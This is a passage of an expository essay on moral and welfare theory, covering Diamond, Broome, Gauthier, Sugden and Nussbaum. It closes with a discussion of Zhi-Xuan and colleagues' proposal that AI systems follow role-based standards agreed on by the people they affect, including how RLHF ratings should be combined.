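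Peter Diamond objected to the second condition in 1967. Suppose two patients need the same kidney equally, and a hospital can give it to either patient or toss a coin. If getting the kidney is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0, the total is 1 whichever patient the hospital picks. The expected total from the toss is also 1, so all three options are equally good under Harsanyi's formula. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both patients a fair chance.

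John Broome answers by including the unfairness in the outcome. A patient who loses because a doctor simply picked the other one has been wronged as well as denied the kidney. If that wrong is worth −0.1, picking a patient gives a total of 0.9, and the toss is better. This preserves the formula, but somebody has to decide that unfairness harms the loser, and how much. As with Sen's last apple, the theory works once we have described the options properly, but it includes no method for doing so.

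### Morality as a bargain

Harsanyi's formula can require one person to lose a great deal so that others gain slightly more. David Gauthier wanted a morality that every self-interested person would have reason to accept. In his Tanner Lectures, he reasoned that if rational choice requires justice, then either egoists can be just or egoism isn't rational. He developed his answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

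The main difficulty is that a selfish person who has made a bargain may do better by breaking it. Suppose two people get 3 each if they both keep a bargain and 1 each if they both break it. If only one breaks it, that person gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each person does better by breaking the bargain, whatever the other does. Gauthier replied that people can partly tell what others are like, and that they make bargains with those they trust.

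Suppose half of a population always cheats, and the other half keeps bargains only with people who seem trustworthy. If two trustworthy people recognise each other 80% of the time and a cheat fools a trustworthy person 20% of the time, trustworthy people get 1.7 on average and cheats get 1.4, so people do better by being trustworthy. But if the figures are 60% and 40%, trustworthy people get 1.4 and cheats get 1.8. Gauthier's argument therefore depends on how well people can judge character.

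He also proposed terms for the bargain. Each person first claims the most she could gain from cooperating, and the parties then choose the outcome that minimizes the largest fraction of a claim that anyone gives up. Two partners who could divide an extra $100 however they like would each claim all of it, give up half and take $50. Nobody may improve her starting position by making others worse off, so a robber can't offer to stop robbing people in return for a payment.

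A morality of mutual benefit gives capable people a reason to treat each other fairly, but no reason to be fair to someone who has nothing to offer them. Gauthier accepted this, and said that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside such a morality. A defender can say that parents would bargain on behalf of a disabled child, but Gauthier deliberately assumed that the parties take no interest in each other's welfare, so that justice wouldn't depend on affection. If the child's protection comes from her parents' love, an orphan with the same disability is unprotected. Most people think the orphan's claim to protection is at least as strong, which is hard to explain if morality is only a bargain.

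### The freedom to get what one may want

Robert Sugden also values mutual benefit, but he doesn't assume that people have consistent preferences to bargain with. In a 2004 article and in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposed judging economic arrangements by people's opportunities to get whatever they may turn out to want and are willing to pay for.

This suits Joe, the cafeteria customer who may have no true preference between cake and fruit. If the cafeteria sells both, he can have whichever he wants when he gets there. Sugden proved that competitive markets do well by a similar standard. Roughly, when a group of people could make a trade they might all want, the market already gives them the opportunity to make it, even if their wants are unstable.

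Sugden's view is most convincing as a defence against officials who want to correct harmless choices. It is less convincing when people want fewer options, as the Filipino bank customers who locked up their own savings did. Sugden's ideal person treats all her choices, past and future, as her own, so she has no wish to restrict her future choices. The savers seem to have had a different attitude, and it is hard to call that a mistake without correcting their preferences.

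Opportunities are also difficult to compare without asking what people want. Adding curry to a menu of soup and salad gives Ana more opportunity, but if curry replaces the soup, whether she has a better opportunity depends on what she is likely to want. And markets offer people only what they can afford, which in Jayamma's case was very little. Nussbaum agrees with Sugden that governments should secure opportunities and leave people free not to use them. But she starts from a list of opportunities that she thinks everyone should have, including health and bodily safety, and she defends it mainly by arguing about what a good human life requires. Her list would do more for Jayamma than Sugden's criterion would, but it relies on a judgement that some people reject.

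### Standards for a role

Some AI researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that a system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that neither this sum nor a single user's preferences is the right target. They propose that each AI system follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant would.

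They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Raters who compare two answers are usually judging which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and may not be saying which they would enjoy more. Their ratings are then evidence about a standard, which affects how developers should combine them. If most users would enjoy a chatbot that copies stories from published authors, a simple majority favours copying, but a developer who cares about ownership might give those authors a veto. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a developer might give more weight to the people it targets.

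Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe what a good assistant would do when a person's preferences aren't enough to guide it. If Ana can't choose between the law firm and the orchestra, the assistant helps her understand both jobs and doesn't pretend to know which is better. If her values change, it lets them change without steering her towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If she is angry and asks for help hurting someone, it may try to talk her out of it or refuse.

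The case for such standards is partly practical. Inferring and maximising everyone's preferences is probably impossible to compute, and no developer has much incentive to build a system that serves everyone impartially. Whoever controlled such a system would also have enormous power. People can agree on standards, such as cars stopping at red lights, even when they disagree about what matters most in life.

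Negotiators can hardly agree on a standard without consulting preferences. Readers want the stories and authors want control over their work, and a rule that ignored both wishes would be arbitrary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as information about people's values and want the parties to justify standards to each other with reasons. An author who would lose her living has a stronger claim than a reader who would miss an hour's entertainment, even if thousands of readers would each miss as much, though a sum of utilities could favour the readers if there were enough of them.

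When people can't agree on standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using those they would agree on in an imagined negotiation, or letting each group run its own system if that does little harm to others. Separate systems are a sensible answer for matters of taste. Imagined agreement raises the same problem as Harsanyi's true preferences, since somebody has to decide how informed and reasonable the negotiators are. If the negotiators seek only their own advantage, they may also leave out people with nothing to offer, as Gauthier's negotiators did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the stronger requirement that nobody affected could reasonably reject the standard. This protects people with no bargaining power, but somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and the agreement can't supply that judgement.

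In real negotiations, someone has to decide whom to invite. A developer who consults only paying users will probably adopt a different rule about copied stories than one who also consults authors, and neither group's preferences can establish which of them the developer should consult.
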